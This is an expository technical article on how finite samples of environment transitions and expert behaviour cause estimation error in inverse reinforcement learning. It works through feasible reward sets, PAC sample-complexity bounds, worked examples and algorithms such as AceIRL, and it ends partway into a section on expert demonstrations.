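# Estimation error from finite samples in inverse reinforcement learning

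## What inverse reinforcement learning estimates and where sampling enters

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an agent assumed to pursue it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, a numerical score for what happens at each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) showed which rewards fit a given behaviour and gave three algorithms for choosing one.

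Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) point out in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people often struggle to write down what they want from a task but can demonstrate it. In driving, for example, a programmer would find it hard to say exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign (a case from Jordan Alexander's *Learning from humans*, 2018), but recordings of human drivers are easy to get. Some researchers want the reward to train a machine, and others want it for its own sake, for instance to model what an animal wants.

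The learner (the person or program inferring the reward) usually has only samples of how the environment responds to actions and of what the expert does. The idealized problem assumes that both are known exactly, for every action and situation. Estimating them from samples introduces errors, which carry over into the inferred reward.

### Basic definitions

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice. It consists of states, actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). For a taxi driver, the state might be the current junction and whether a passenger is aboard, the actions might be the possible turns, and the reward might be the fare minus the cost of fuel. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, such as a 0.8 probability of turning left at the station.

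The theory adds up rewards over time in two ways. The first multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a fare two turns away counts for 0.81 of its face value. The second stops after a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon, as when a shift ends after 40 turns. Under discounting, 1/(1 − γ) acts roughly as a horizon.

The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected total reward from state s onwards:

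V(s) = E[r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

A driver who receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, with γ = 0.9, has a value of 10. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total reward when the driver takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage of that action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If turning left is worth 12 and following the policy is worth 10, turning left has an advantage of 2. A policy is optimal when no action in any state has a positive advantage, so this driver's policy is not optimal.

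The occupancy measure d(s, a) is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state and action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) scales it so that the frequencies sum to 1. With γ = 0.9, a junction that the driver leaves on the first turn and never returns to gets a weight of 0.1. Other authors omit the scaling, so their frequencies sum to 1/(1 − γ). A policy's expected total reward is a sum of rewards weighted by these frequencies, so an expert is optimal under a candidate reward exactly when that reward satisfies a set of linear inequalities.

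### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Russell's original statement was informal, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* reproduces it: given measurements of an agent's behaviour over time, its sensory inputs if needed, and a model of the environment if available, determine the reward function being optimised. Ng and Russell made this precise for an MDP with its reward removed. Suppose that rewards depend on the state only, and number the actions so that the expert always takes action 1. Let P₁ and Pₐ be the tables of transition probabilities for action 1 and for some other action a. The expert is optimal under the reward vector R exactly when, for every other action a,

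(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the expert's policy, so the condition requires the expected value of the next state to be at least as high after the expert's action as after any alternative.

A reward of zero everywhere meets the condition, whatever the expert does. So does any other constant, since nothing the expert does can then matter. Multiplying a fitting reward by a positive number gives another fitting reward. And there is a subtler family, called potential shaping. Pick any function Φ of the state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory the additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking stays put. (Adding a constant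 to every reward is the special case where Φ is itself constant.)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that positive rescaling and potential shaping preserve the optimal policy in every environment, and that any other change may fail to do so unless one assumes more about the MDP. But in one known environment with one known expert, many more changes to the reward keep the expert optimal. For example, one can lower by any amount the reward of any action that the expert never takes.

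Ng and Russell called this surplus of solutions degeneracy and chose among them heuristically. They used a linear program to find rewards that make the expert's action much better than the next best, with a penalty on large rewards. These criteria are reasonable, but they come from the analyst rather than the data.

Later work estimates the feasible reward set, which contains all reward functions under which the expert's policy is optimal, instead of choosing one of them. This set appeals to statisticians because the environment and the expert's policy determine it completely, so the estimation target and the error are both well defined. Definitions of the set differ in where the expert must be optimal. Metelli and colleagues require the expert to act optimally in every state at every stage. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, require only that the expert's expected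 total reward from the start be the highest attainable, so the learner does not need to know what the expert would do in states the expert never visits.

### Three kinds of access to data

The learner has the most freedom with a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Lazzati and colleagues also let the learner name a state and receive one action drawn from the expert's policy. In the taxi example, the learner can place a simulated cab at any junction and try any turn, as many times as its sample limit allows.

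Interaction through trajectories only, which the literature calls a forward model, is more restrictive. The learner must start where the process starts and take actions to reach the states where it wants data. Some states are nearly impossible to reach, so the learner can't find out what happens there from any practical number of trajectories. Metelli and colleagues conclude that one can no longer require an accurate reward at every state. They suggest averaging the error over the states a policy visits, then taking the largest such average over all policies.

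A learner given a fixed set of demonstrations collects no further data. This is usually the case when exploration could crash a helicopter or hurt someone on the road. The demonstrations contain no data on states the expert didn't visit. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao et al., 2023) gives algorithms for this setting and for one in which the learner can both explore the environment and query the expert. Its guarantee for the second setting uses a stronger measure of accuracy.

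Papers often combine different kinds of access to the environment and the expert. In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) give the learner a generative model of the environment but only a finite batch of expert trajectories, with no further queries to the expert. A sample-size claim in this field is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts environment samples, expert trajectories or both.

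### Where the errors come from

The learner estimates the transition probability p(s′ | s, a) as the fraction of trials of action a in state s that ended in s′. Where there have been no trials, Metelli and colleagues assign equal probability to every next state as a placeholder. An error in these probabilities changes the apparent consequences of an action, and so changes which rewards make the expert look optimal.

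The learner also estimates the expert's behaviour by counting. If the expert is exactly optimal, the precise frequencies matter little. Such an expert takes only optimal actions, so the learner mainly needs to know which actions the expert ever takes. The estimate suffers when the demonstrations happen to miss an action that the expert takes rarely. The frequencies matter more for experts who choose at random by design, because their probabilities reflect how much better one action is than another.

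Truncating trajectories introduces a bias, because the discounted sums run over infinitely many steps and recordings are finite. A recording of H steps leaves out a fraction γ^H of the total discounted weight. With 50 steps, that fraction is about 0.5% for γ = 0.9 and about 60% for γ = 0.99. Getting it under 1% with γ = 0.99 takes 459 steps. Collecting more trajectories of the same length does not reduce this bias.

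A further error appears in continuous spaces, where the expert's optimality amounts to infinitely many inequalities, one for each state and action. No computer can check them all, so Kamoutsi and colleagues impose them only on a finite random sample of states and actions. The reward they find may therefore violate inequalities outside the sample. This error would remain even if the learner knew the environment and the expert perfectly.

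Finally, the learner's class of rewards may not contain the true one. A learner who models the reward as a weighted sum of ten chosen features can at best find the nearest such sum. Kamoutsi and colleagues bound this error by the distance from the true reward and value function to the closest functions in the chosen classes. The error is zero if the classes contain both true functions, and otherwise no amount of data removes it. Kamoutsi and colleagues add that the learner probably needs more features if every choice of functions from these classes violates the optimality conditions by a large amount.

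Each of these errors has its own remedy, so the better analyses separate them. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, proves a finite-sample bound with separate terms for the errors from estimating the expert's policy, approximating functions within a finite-dimensional class, and computing the answer with a noisy iterative procedure.

Ambiguity is separate from these errors. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, model a data source as a function f that maps a reward to data, which may be an entire probability distribution. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no number of samples can distinguish R₁ from R₂. Ambiguity is the size of the true feasible reward set, whereas sampling error is the difference between the estimated set and the true one.

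Conventions can shrink the set without adding any information about the expert. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes the scale but still admits the uniform reward, a constant under which every expert is optimal. Kamoutsi and colleagues add a linear constraint that excludes all constant rewards.

According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity is harmless if every reward compatible with the data leads to the same result in the intended use, because the learner can then pick any of them. For example, two rewards that differ by potential shaping have the same optimal routes for the taxi driver. The all-zero reward is also in the feasible reward set, but it makes every route equally good, so a learner that returns it has learned nothing useful.

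### PAC guarantees, consistency and Hoeffding's inequality

Sample complexity is the number of samples needed to reach a chosen standard of accuracy. The usual standard is the PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee that the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For the feasible reward set, Metelli and colleagues measure the error by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets, which is the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other. If this distance is small, every truly feasible reward has a close neighbour in the estimated set, and the estimated set contains no reward far from the true set.

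Consistency is a weaker property, requiring only that an estimate converge to its target, at any speed, as the number of samples grows without limit. A consistent estimate of the feasible reward set converges to that set, so it still does not identify the expert's own reward.

Many of the bounds rest on inequalities like one due to Wassily Hoeffding. Take n independent draws, each between 0 and 1, with true mean p and sample mean p̂. Then

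P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Suppose a learner wants to estimate a single transition probability to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or 738 simulator calls. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of calls, while cutting the chance of failure tenfold, to 0.5%, raises it only from 738 to 1,199. The pattern 1/ε² times log(1/δ), which recurs throughout this literature, comes from this calculation.

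### A two-action example

This example is close to one that Metelli and colleagues use, and is small enough to work out completely. An agent chooses once between action L, which leads to a good state with probability 0.55, and action R, which leads there with probability 0.45. Otherwise, the agent reaches a bad state. The reward depends only on the state reached: x for the good state and y for the bad one, both between −1 and 1. The learner knows that the expert always picks L, but has to estimate the two probabilities from n simulator samples per action.

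Under the true probabilities, L is worth 0.55x + 0.45y and R is worth 0.45x + 0.55y. The difference is 0.10(x − y), so L is optimal exactly when x ≥ y. The feasible reward set is therefore the half of the square of possible rewards where the good state is worth at least as much as the bad one. It contains both (x, y) = (1, −1) and (x, y) = (0, 0). The learner would face this ambiguity even with perfect knowledge.

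When the learner uses estimates in place of the true probabilities, the difference becomes (p̂_L − p̂_R)(x − y), and only the sign of the first factor affects the feasible reward set. The learner therefore recovers this set exactly if the estimates are in the same order as the true probabilities, however rough they are. If the order is reversed, the learner gets the opposite half of the square and infers that the expert prefers the bad state.

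Each estimate has variance 0.55 × 0.45 / n. With n = 50, the difference between the two estimates has mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.0995, so a reversal occurs when the difference falls about one standard deviation or more below its mean. The normal approximation puts the chance of this at about 16%. An exact count gives about 13.5% for a strict reversal and about 5% for a tie, in which case every reward looks feasible. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the difference, bounds the chance of a reversal or a tie above by exp(−n × 0.10²).

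| Samples per action | Chance of reversal (normal approximation) | Hoeffding's upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 90% |
| 50 | 16% | 61% |
| 200 | 2.2% | 14% |
| 500 | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | about 3.5 in a million | about 45 in a million |

The limit is loose because Hoeffding's inequality must hold for any distribution on the interval. Reducing the chance of a reversal to 5% takes about 134 samples per action under the normal approximation and 300 under Hoeffding's inequality.

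When the order does flip, the error is large. The reward x = 1, y = −1 belongs to the true set, and the nearest reward in the estimated set is x = y = 0, at a distance of 1. The Hausdorff distance is thus 0 when the order is right and 1 when it is wrong, so guaranteeing an error of at most ε requires as many samples for ε = 0.9 as for ε = 0.01.

The number of samples needed depends instead on the gap between the two probabilities. If they were 0.51 and 0.49, the learner would need about 25 times as many samples for the same confidence. Because the gap can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every problem of this kind, though the estimate is still consistent for any particular gap above zero. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) found a similar difficulty in larger problems with state-only rewards.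 In borderline cases, where some alternative action always ties with the expert's, a slight error in the estimated transitions can leave no non-zero reward that fits, and they conclude that a guarantee would require infinitely many samples.

Much of the jump's size comes from requiring the reward to depend only on the state. Suppose the simulator returns p̂_L = 0.48 and p̂_R = 0.52, and the reward is again x = 1, y = −1. Under these estimates, L looks worse than R by 0.08. If the reward may also depend on the action, adding a bonus of 0.08 for choosing L makes the expert optimal again, and the new reward is very close to the original. Small errors in the transition probabilities then produce small errors in the feasible reward set.

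## Errors from sampling the environment with a simulator

In the two-action example, a small bonus for the expert's action compensated for an error in the estimated transitions. The same correction works in any finite problem with a horizon, and it limits how much the feasible reward set can change when the estimates are wrong. To isolate this source of error, suppose the learner knows the expert's policy and has to estimate only the transitions.

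The setting, from Metelli and colleagues, has H stages and a reward r_h(s, a) that lies between −1 and 1 and may change from stage to stage.

### The form of every feasible reward

Ng and Russell's inequalities test whether a given reward is feasible. An explicit formula does more, because it generates all the feasible rewards. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues derived it for discounted problems in *Provably efficient learning of transferable rewards* (2021), and Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to a finite horizon. A reward is feasible exactly when it has the form

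r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Σ p_h(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) − c_h(s, a) · 1[the expert never takes a in s at stage h].

The sum runs over next states s′. V_h can be any function of the state, with V_{H+1} = 0, and c_h(s, a) is any non-negative penalty. The bracketed term equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only to actions the expert never takes.

Moving the sum to the left-hand side shows why this works. The immediate reward plus the expected next value equals V_h(s) for every action the expert takes, and V_h(s) minus a penalty for every other action. The expert therefore cannot gain by deviating, so the expert is optimal and V_h is the expert's value function. Conversely, the formula gives any feasible reward if V_h is the expert's value function under that reward and c_h(s, a) is the amount by which the value of action a falls short of V_h(s).

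The first two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −V, averaged over next states. Every feasible reward is therefore a shaped version of a simple reward that is zero for the actions the expert takes and zero or negative for all others.

### From transition error to reward error

Take a reward r that is feasible under the true probabilities p, and suppose the learner has estimates p̂. Keep the same V and c, and replace p by p̂:

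r̃_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Σ p̂_h(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) − c_h(s, a) · 1[the expert never takes a in s at stage h].

By the formula, r̃ is feasible under the estimates. Subtracting r cancels V_h and the penalty, leaving

r̃_h(s, a) − r_h(s, a) = Σ (p_h(s′ | s, a) − p̂_h(s′ | s, a)) V_{h+1}(s′).

After stage h there are H − h stages left, each paying between −1 and 1, so V_{h+1} lies between −(H − h) and H − h. Hence

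|r̃_h(s, a) − r_h(s, a)| ≤ (H − h) ‖p_h(· | s, a) − p̂_h(· | s, a)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over all next states. The remaining horizon multiplies the error because a wrong guess about the next state affects every later stage. At the last stage the error is zero, since nothing follows.

In the two-action example, the good state had reward 1 and the bad state −1, and the estimated probabilities of reaching the good state were 0.48 for L and 0.52 for R instead of 0.55 and 0.45. Each estimated distribution is off by 0.07 on both next states, or 0.14 in total. The substitution changes the reward for choosing L from 0 to 0.14 and the reward for choosing R from 0 to −0.14. L is then better than R by 0.20 under the estimates, as it was under the true probabilities. The bonus of 0.08 was smaller because it only made L as good as R.

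Now let the good and bad states go on paying 1 and −1 for 11 stages, in a problem with 12. Their values become 11 and −11, and the same estimates push the reward for L to 1.54, which is outside the permitted range. Metelli and colleagues point out that the analyses of 2021 and 2022 did not rule this out. Their fix is to divide the whole reward by 1 + η, where η is the largest error |r̃ − r| over all states, actions and stages. Dividing by a positive number keeps the expert optimal, and since |r̃| is at most 1 + η, the result lies between −1 and 1. The distance from the original reward is then

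|r − r̃/(1 + η)| ≤ (|r − r̃| + η|r|) / (1 + η) ≤ 2η/(1 + η).

In the 12-stage example, η is 1.54. The reward for L becomes 1.54/2.54, or 0.61, and no reward changes by more than that. The general bound allows changes of up to 1.21.

### The continuity theorem

The construction gives each truly feasible reward a neighbour in the estimated set. Swapping p and p̂ gives each reward in the estimated set a neighbour in the true one. This is what the Hausdorff distance measures, if the distance between two rewards is their largest difference at any state, action and stage. Metelli and colleagues' theorem, for a known expert policy, is that

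distance(true set, estimated set) ≤ 2ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ = max (H − h + 1) ‖p_h(· | s, a) − p̂_h(· | s, a)‖₁

and the maximum runs over states, actions and stages. (The factor H − h + 1 is slightly larger than the derivation requires.) As the estimates approach the truth, ρ goes to zero and so does the distance. (This requires that rewards may depend on the action, unlike in the two-action example.)

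In practice, the theorem requires very accurate transition estimates. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.1, ρ must be at most 0.053. With 12 stages, the learner then has to know every first-stage transition distribution to within a total error of 0.0044. The theorem is of little use when errors are large, since two rewards between −1 and 1 can never differ by more than 2.

### Uniform sampling

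The simplest way to get such estimates is to sample everything equally. In each round of the algorithm that Metelli and colleagues analyse, the learner draws one next state for every combination of state, action and stage. With S states and A actions, a round costs SAH samples. After n rounds the learner computes an error limit for each combination,

w_h(s, a) = 2√2 (H − h + 1) √(β(n)/n), with β(n) = log(SAH/δ) + (S − 1) log(e(1 + n/(S − 1))),

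and stops once the largest of these limits is at most ε. The logarithms are natural.

The limit comes from three inequalities. A concentration inequality, used here in place of Hoeffding's, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each estimated distribution and the true one is at most β(n)/n for all combinations and all n simultaneously. This divergence measures how easily one can distinguish two distributions from their samples. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total error ‖p − p̂‖₁ by the square root of twice the divergence, and the continuity theorem bounds the Hausdorff distance by 2ρ.

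Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm stops after

H³SA/ε² × (log(1/δ) + S)

samples. Two of the three factors of H come from the remaining horizon, which multiplies the transition error and enters the sample size squared. The third is there because the transitions may differ at each stage, so the learner has to estimate them H times over. If they are the same at every stage, the learner can pool the samples and H³ becomes H².

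### Two families of hard problems

Metelli and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order. For any algorithm with the PAC guarantee, some problem requires that many samples on average, up to a constant. Their proof uses two families of problems in which the expert always takes the same action, a₀.

In one family of problems, every action from each of many states leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and the process then stays there. The possible exception is a single action a* at one state and stage h, which leads to X with probability 1/2 + x. Suppose the reward is −1 per stage in X and 1 per stage in Y. If a* is an exception, choosing it lowers expected future reward by 2x(H − h), so another action a₀ at that state remains optimal even when its immediate reward is lower than that of a* by this amount. If a* is not an exception, such a reward is infeasible, and the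 nearest feasible one differs from it by x(H − h).

To reach accuracy ε, a learner must therefore tell the two cases apart when x(H − h) is 2ε, which makes x about 2ε/H. Distinguishing a coin with bias x from a fair one takes on the order of log(1/δ)/x² tosses, or H²/ε² × log(1/δ). The learner has to check all of the roughly SAH combinations of state, action and step where the unusual action could be.

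The other family changes the probabilities of many next states slightly. The expert's action leads to each of m next states with probability 1/m, where m is about half of S. Any other action makes half of these states more likely by a fraction x, and the rest less likely by the same fraction. A reward can be −1 in exactly the states that became more likely and 1 in the others, so each pattern of changes has its own feasible reward set. Metelli and colleagues show that at least 2^(m/5) patterns are far enough apart that the learner has to distinguish them. Identifying one of them requires information proportional to m, while each sample provides information proportional to x². The number of samples needed per combination is thus of order S × H²/ε², which accounts for the S in the bound.

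Which term matters more depends on the problem. With ten states, S exceeds log(1/δ) unless δ is below about 1 in 22,000.

The S term also appears in reward-free exploration, where an agent studies an environment before receiving a reward to maximise. In both settings, the estimates must be accurate enough for any reward, including one that happens to correlate with their errors.

### The bounds in numbers

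In a small town with ten junctions, four possible turns at each, and a taxi shift of 12 turns, one round of uniform sampling takes 480 simulator calls. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the stopping rule depends only on n, so one can calculate the stopping point before drawing any samples.

| Quantity | Samples |
|---|---|
| Lower bound recomputed from the hidden-action family | 17,200 |
| Lower bound as printed in the earlier version | 25,200 |
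| Upper bound as printed in the earlier version | 7.2 billion |
| Stopping point of the rule used in the proof | 8.2 billion |
| Upper bound as printed in the published version | 14.9 billion |
| Stopping point of the rule as printed in the published version | 17.2 billion |

The published version of the paper defines the stopping rule with an extra factor of 2 under the square root. With that factor, the algorithm stops at 17.2 billion samples, which is above the published upper bound of 14.9 billion. The proof uses the rule given above, without the extra factor, and the algorithm then stops at 8.2 billion samples, so the published bound is valid only for the rule in the proof. The earlier version's upper bound of 7.2 billion is too small for either rule.

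The lower bound needs care as well. The published theorem gives only the order of growth and assumes ε ≤ 1/64, which excludes this example. The earlier version by Metelli and colleagues has explicit constants,

H³SA/(1024 ε²) × (½ log(1/δ) + S/5),

and this comes to about 25,200. But the proof does not support that number here. It justifies the average of the bounds from the two families, whereas the printed expression is their sum. Besides, the argument for the reweighting family assumes at least 16 states and 131 stages.

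The hidden-action family does cover the example. Putting the numbers into the last general inequality of its proof, and choosing the best range of stages in which to hide the action, gives about 17,200 samples. That is 318 samples at each of 54 combinations. (The proof also uses a loose bound on the divergence between the biased coin and the fair one. With the exact value, the result rises to about 69,000.)

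So the algorithm uses nearly half a million times as many samples as the recomputed lower bound. The two bounds grow at the same rate in H, S, A and ε, up to logarithmic factors, but we can infer little from this about how many samples a learner needs for a particular town.

Some of the excess is easy to remove. Most of β(n) comes from requiring the rule to be valid at every n simultaneously. Uniform sampling also takes as many samples at late stages, where errors matter little, as at early ones. Suppose instead that the learner fixes the sample sizes in advance. The total error ‖p − p̂‖₁ is twice the largest overestimate of the probability of any group of next states. With ten states there are 1,022 such groups, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to each. Combining this with the sharper factor H − h and the full form 2ρ/(1 + ρ) gives about 11,900 × (12 − h)² samples for each state and action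 at stage h, and none at the last stage.

The total is 241 million samples, 34 times fewer than the 8.2 billion. That is still about 14,000 times the lower bound, and these calculations don't show where the true requirement lies between the two. If a turn has the same consequences at any point in the shift, samples can be pooled, and the rule in the proof stops at about 670 million samples instead of 8.2 billion.

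### Other measures of error

All these figures are for the largest error in the reward itself, in the worst case over the feasible set. Other measures of error lead to different sample sizes.

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) used a more lenient measure. It fixes one reference reward in the true set and another in the estimated set, and checks only whether each has a close neighbour in the other set. Each reference reward has a single value function, so the learner needs an accurate average of that function over next states, not an accurate probability for every group of next states. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in this average regardless of the number of next states.

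In the fixed-size plan above, the change would shrink the logarithmic factor from 16.5 to 10.2. With 1,000 states, the factor would fall from about 707 to 15. This is why the 2021 bound for discounted problems, of order γ²SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), has no extra factor of S. That bound also applies to the error in optimal Q-values, the values of actions when the agent behaves optimally afterwards.

Someone who wants the reward in order to train a machine will care more about the resulting behaviour. Suppose r and r̂ differ by at most ε everywhere. Any policy's total reward then changes by at most Hε when one replaces the other, and so do the optimal Q-values. Let π be optimal under r, and let π̂ be optimal under r̂. The loss from using π̂ when r is the true reward splits into three parts:

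V^π(r) − V^π̂(r) = [V^π(r) − V^π(r̂)] + [V^π(r̂) − V^π̂(r̂)] + [V^π̂(r̂) − V^π̂(r)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ is optimal under r̂. The other two are each at most Hε, so the loss is at most 2Hε.

For the taxi, a reward error of 0.1 could lower the total reward for a shift, which lies between −12 and 12, by up to 2.4. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 using this bound, the learner would have to reduce the reward error by a factor of 24, which takes roughly 576 times as many samples. Fewer may be enough, since 2Hε is only an upper limit, and Metelli and colleagues did not prove lower bounds for either the Q-value or the policy measure.

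The guarantee also constrains behaviour less than it may seem to, because it pairs each recovered reward with some feasible reward, not necessarily the expert's own. A learner who picks the all-zero reward, which is in both the recovered and feasible sets, meets the accuracy standard perfectly. Metelli and colleagues list as an open question how accuracy over the whole set relates to accuracy for a single reward chosen by a particular rule.

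### Exploring without a simulator

Lindner and colleagues study a learner that has only a forward model, starts every episode at a fixed state, and asks the expert for an action at the states it visits. Unlike the analysis so far, their algorithm, AceIRL (active exploration for inverse reinforcement learning), estimates the expert's policy as well as the transitions.

Lindner and colleagues aim for a policy that performs well from the starting state. They take the best policy for the recovered reward in the estimated environment and compare it with the best policy for the true reward and transitions, evaluating both under the true reward and transitions. Errors in states that are hard to reach therefore matter little. Every truly feasible reward must be matched by a recovered reward that meets the accuracy standard, and every recovered reward by a truly feasible one.

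AceIRL starts with the uncertainty of the reward at each state, action and stage, which shrinks as 1/√n with the number of visits. It then defines the total uncertainty of an action as the uncertainty of its own reward plus the expected uncertainty of what follows, assuming that the agent always chooses the most uncertain continuation. Finding the policy that accumulates the most uncertainty is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with uncertainty in place of reward. The simple version, AceIRL Greedy, follows that policy, updates its estimates and repeats until the total uncertainty at the initial state is below ε/4.

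The full version makes two changes. It picks the exploration policy that it predicts will reduce the uncertainty most over the next batch of episodes, and it ignores uncertainty about policies that are clearly bad under the current estimates. Each update then requires solving a convex optimization problem.

Both versions need at most on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Lindner and colleagues prove the same order for uniform sampling with a simulator, so giving up the simulator does not change the worst-case rate. The fifth power is consistent with the earlier results, since uniform sampling needs a factor of H³ for accuracy in the reward and converting reward error to policy loss contributes another factor of H².

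However, the bound has no extra factor of S. Lindner and colleagues state their criterion for every reward in the set, but they rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to one value function at a time. Metelli and colleagues therefore class the result with the reference-pair guarantees. They add that the rewards AceIRL recovers need not stay within a fixed range.

The full version has a second bound, of order H⁴SA/ε² × (ε′/gap)². ε′ is the accuracy reached one update before the end, and the gap is the advantage of the best action over its closest competitor, under the feasible reward nearest to the recovered one. This bound is tighter than the general one when the gap is larger than ε′/√H. A learner cannot check this condition in advance, because the gap depends on the unknown environment.

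Lindner and colleagues tested the algorithms in simulation by counting the samples needed to bring the regret below 0.4, on a scale where 0 is the best policy and 1 is the worst possible. The Four Paths environment has four chains of states with different random transition probabilities and a goal at the end of one of them. The table gives averages over 50 runs, with 50 episodes per update in the first two environments and one episode per update in the others.

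| Environment | Simulator, uniform sampling | Random exploration | AceIRL Greedy | AceIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double Chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 78 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 45 | 46 | 48 |
| Random MDPs | 22 | 22 | 23 | 21 |

AceIRL clearly beats random exploration in the two environments where the learner has to travel a long way to learn anything. On Gridworld and the random MDPs, the exploration methods perform about equally well. In Four Paths, AceIRL needs almost six times as many samples as uniform sampling with a simulator, even though their worst-case bounds are of the same order.

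AceIRL Greedy does worse than random exploration in Four Paths, so exploring where current uncertainty is largest isn't always a good strategy. Both versions need more samples when updates are less frequent. With 200 episodes per update in Four Paths, AceIRL needs 16,160 samples and AceIRL Greedy needs 52,000. A regret of 0.4 is a lenient threshold, although Lindner and colleagues report similar conclusions for others.

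### Problems with a strict margin

Komanduru and Honorio seek a single reward rather than the whole feasible set. This reward depends only on the state and must make the expert's policy optimal in the true environment. It may be very different from the reward the expert is pursuing.

Their analysis covers discounted problems with a strict margin. The expert is optimal under a reward R when F·R ≥ 0 for every row F of Ng and Russell's matrix (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹. The margin condition requires that, for some β > 0, there is a reward R* with ‖R*‖₁ = 1 and F·R* ≥ β for every row, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the entries' absolute values. This excludes the borderline cases that no finite sample can settle. The learner computes estimates F̂ from sampled transitions and chooses the reward R̂ that minimizes ‖R̂‖₁ subject to F̂·R̂ ≥ 1 for every row.

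Suppose every entry of F̂ is within e of the corresponding entry of F, with e < β. The reward R*/(β − e) satisfies the learner's constraints, because F̂·R* is at least β − e. As R̂ is the smallest reward that does so, ‖R̂‖₁ is at most 1/(β − e). In the true environment, then,

F·R̂ ≥ 1 − e‖R̂‖₁ ≥ 1 − e/(β − e),

which is non-negative whenever e ≤ β/2. An estimate accurate to half the margin is enough.

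With n states and k actions, Komanduru and Honorio prove that the following number of samples suffices:

m ≥ 64/(αβ²) × (((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)² × log(4nk/δ).

Here α is a lower limit on the probability of reaching each state from the starting state in one step. The paper summarises the bound as growing on the order of n² log(nk), which treats α as a constant. But α is at most 1/n, because the probabilities of reaching the n states sum to 1, so the bound grows at least as fast as n³ log(nk).

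The formula gives large sample sizes even for tiny problems. One of the paper's experiments has five states, five actions, γ = 0.1 and a margin of about 0.0032. With α at its maximum of 1/5 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 710 million samples. Raising γ to 0.9 with the same margin increases this to about 50 trillion.

Experiments used 30 randomly generated problems of this size and 30 with seven states and seven actions. A run counted as a success if the expert's policy was optimal for the recovered reward under the true transitions. The success rate reached 100% just above the sample size given by the theory. Ng and Russell's linear program, given the same transition estimates, did far worse.

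In practice the learner doesn't know β. Komanduru and Honorio point out that the learner can still check a solution afterwards with the inequality F·R̂ ≥ 1 − e‖R̂‖₁. The sample size and α give a value of e that holds with high probability, and the solution gives ‖R̂‖₁. The reward passes this check if ‖R̂‖₁ is well below 1/e. The check applies only to the reward the learner has chosen, and does not show how close the rest of the estimated set is to the truth.

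Komanduru and Honorio also proved a lower bound for problems with a strict margin, in *A lower bound for the sample complexity of inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). As Metelli and colleagues summarise it, the learner needs on the order of S log S trajectories to identify a reward when there are two actions and sampling starts in each state equally often. Because the task is to pick the right reward from a finite list, the bound does not depend on an accuracy ε and can't be compared directly with the S² growth for recovering the whole feasible set.

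## Errors from a finite set of expert demonstrations

If the learner knows the transitions, it still has to learn the expert's policy. This is often easier than learning the transitions when the expert is exactly optimal. The continuity theorem of Metelli and colleagues has a second term for errors about the expert, which depends only on whether the learner is wrong about which actions the expert ever takes.

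### Finding out which actions the expert takes

If the expert always does the same thing in a given state at a given stage, and the learner can query the expert at any state and stage, one query for each pair is enough to learn the expert's policy. In the town with ten junctions and a shift of 12 turns, that makes 120 queries, or ten if the driver's choice at each junction stays the same throughout the shift.

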